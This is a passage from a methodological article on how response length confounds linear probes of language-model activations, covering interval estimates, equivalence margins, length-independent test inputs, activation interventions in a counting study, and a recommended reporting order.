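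Di Cicco also had too little data to answer the question about code repair in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. The first repair fixed only 14 of 266 failed first attempts, and 14 examples are too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions.

Researchers can make the same mistake earlier, when they decide whether to control for length. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes medical researchers who argued that a variable could not have confounded their result because it had no significant association with the outcome. But with 40 correct and 40 wrong responses, a length difference of 0.4 standard deviations is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. If lengths are normally distributed, that difference still gives length alone an AUROC of 0.61, which is enough to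 account for many modest probe results.

A confidence interval for the change in score is more useful than two separate tests. It should use the same resampled problems before and after the control, so that much of the random error cancels. Suppose the AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.66 and each value has a standard error of 0.03. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the interval for the fall is -0.02 to 0.14. If they correlate at 0.9 across resamples, as they may when most of the examples are the same, the interval is 0.03 to 0.09. This second interval excludes zero, so the fall is clearly real, but its cause is still unknown.

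To claim that a probe adds nothing, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude every gain that would matter. In an equivalence test, they decide in advance on the largest gain they consider negligible, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within that margin. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* set the margin at 0.02 in either direction. Adding one of its predictors to a baseline of issue difficulty and model identity changed the pooled AUROC by -0.001, with a 90 percent interval from -0.003 to 0.000, and the other 17 versions also passed the test. Among runs at the same issue, adding that predictor to model identity changed the AUROC by -0.011, with a 95 percent interval from -0.024 to 0.002, which excludes all but a very small gain. These predictors used the text of the runs, so the result does not extend to activations.

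By contrast, in one of Kirin's tests, adding activations to a baseline of token probabilities, proof depth and prompt length raised the AUROC by 0.073, with an interval from -0.014 to 0.162. This gain is not significant, but the interval includes both no gain and a large one. Bulut likewise says that he detected no gain for early signals but did not demonstrate equivalence, because he had set no equivalence margin.

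To show that a probe's AUROC is equivalent to chance within a margin of 0.02, a researcher needs at least 1,100 correct and 1,100 wrong responses, even if the estimate is exactly 0.5. Few studies have that many left after matching.

### Inputs where length and the property vary separately

The methods so far adjust data in which length and the property are already correlated. A more direct approach is to build inputs in which they vary independently. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, did this for counting. In their main task, a model receives a string of identical items and must count them. In six open models, a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt explained 94 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the count when tested on counts left out of its training data. But the number of items is also the length of the sequence, so this probe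 might detect only length.

Dai and Fan therefore mixed the target items with distractors and varied the number of targets independently of the total length. For example, sequences of 40 and of 80 items could each contain 10 or 20 targets. A probe that detected only total length could not predict the count in these sequences. New probes trained on them explained 70 to 99 percent of the variance in the count and 37 to 100 percent of the variance in length, depending on the model, so the activations carry the count separately from length.

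However, the probes trained on identical items did not work on the mixed sequences. We would expect this if they had relied on length, although the distractors may also have changed how the models represent the count. Either way, a nearly perfect score on the original task did not guarantee that a probe would track the count when length no longer correlated with it.

Dai and Fan also report that the probes for count and length use nearly perpendicular directions, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.42. This is weaker evidence than the predictions, because almost any two directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions have a small cosine, typically about 0.02 for two random directions.

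Researchers cannot set the length of a natural response so freely, but they can edit recorded responses and run the edited text through the model. Each correct and each wrong response would need a short and a long version with the same reasoning and the same answer. Suppose a probe trained on ordinary responses gives these average scores:

| | 300 tokens | 900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 0.5 |
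| Wrong | 1.0 | -0.5 |

The extra length lowers the score by 1.5 whether or not the answer is correct, and an error lowers it by 1.0 at either length. Suppose that in ordinary data 80 percent of correct responses are short and 80 percent of wrong ones are long. The average score is then 1.7 for correct responses and -0.2 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.9. Correctness accounts for 1.0 of this gap and length for 0.9. Adjusting for length in the ordinary data would give this division with less confidence, because it relies on the assumption that the short and long responses differ in no other way that affects the score.

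The division is this simple only because the two effects are additive. If length lowered the score more for wrong responses than for correct ones, the share due to length would depend on which class the calculation started from. Padding a response with filler also changes its style, so the activations may respond to the filler rather than the number of tokens. Lengthening the same response in several ways, such as fuller wording, repeated checks and irrelevant remarks, would show whether the effect depends on the kind of padding.

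### Interventions on the activations

Another way to break the link is to change the activations directly. If a linear probe has weights w, adding a vector d to the activations it receives changes its score by w · d, which can be calculated without an experiment. An intervention is informative when it changes earlier layers or earlier tokens and the model then computes the activations the probe receives.

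Dai and Fan found that the effect of an intervention depended on where they made it. At the final token of the prompt, they changed the activations along the direction their probe used to predict the count. The answer stayed the same at almost every layer of every model, even when the change was large. When they instead shifted the activations at all the item positions in the middle layers, the answer moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift. A direction from which a probe predicts the count almost perfectly may therefore have no effect on the answer at the probe's position, even though related information at other positions does.

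Shifts of the same size in a random direction mostly had little effect. But at one layer of one model, they moved the answer by 0.20 per item, compared with 0.34 for shifts in the count direction, so only part of that 0.34 was specific to the count.

They also separated the text from the activations it produces. They ran two sequences of different lengths, replaced the activations of the last few items in one with those from the other, and then added more items. In gpt-oss-20b, the model's answer continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases, although the text still contained the original number of items. Putting a sequence's own activations back changed none of the answers. In two other models, the answer continued exactly from the transplanted count in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases.

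A similar experiment could test a correctness probe. The researcher would shift the length direction across the tokens of a response, let the model finish, and record both the probe's score and the accuracy of the answers. If the score changed and accuracy stayed the same, the probe would depend on length for reasons unrelated to correctness. If both changed, the model's representation of length might help cause the errors, and subtracting it would be a mistake. Merzouk and colleagues have shown that adding such a direction can change how much a model writes. The researcher would therefore need to measure response length separately, since a longer response could change accuracy by itself.

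### What to report, and in what order

The cases above suggest an order in which each result helps to interpret the next.

1. Before training a probe, report the lengths of both classes, the share of responses that reached the token limit, and how well length alone predicts the label. If the classes barely overlap in length, collect different data.
2. State what the probe is for, and how length could be related to the property. A probe that flags likely errors may use length freely. A claim that activations contain something further needs a control, and a diagram of the assumed causes shows whether length is a suitable one.
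3. Report the uncontrolled score beside the length-only and question-only baselines, on the same examples.
4. Report the gain from adding the activations to those baselines, then the score within length bands. If there are several attempts per problem, add the within-problem score. For each figure, give the number of examples left and the population they represent.
5. Give an interval for the change in score, from the same resampled problems. If the claim is that nothing remains, set the margin before looking at the results.
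6. If the score falls, compare it with the score from a random subset of the same size, and check whether score and length are related among responses with the same label.
7. If the score survives, test how well length still predicts the label within the bands, and repeat the control with other measures of length.
8. To claim that the probe does or does not use length, test it on responses whose length varies independently of the property.
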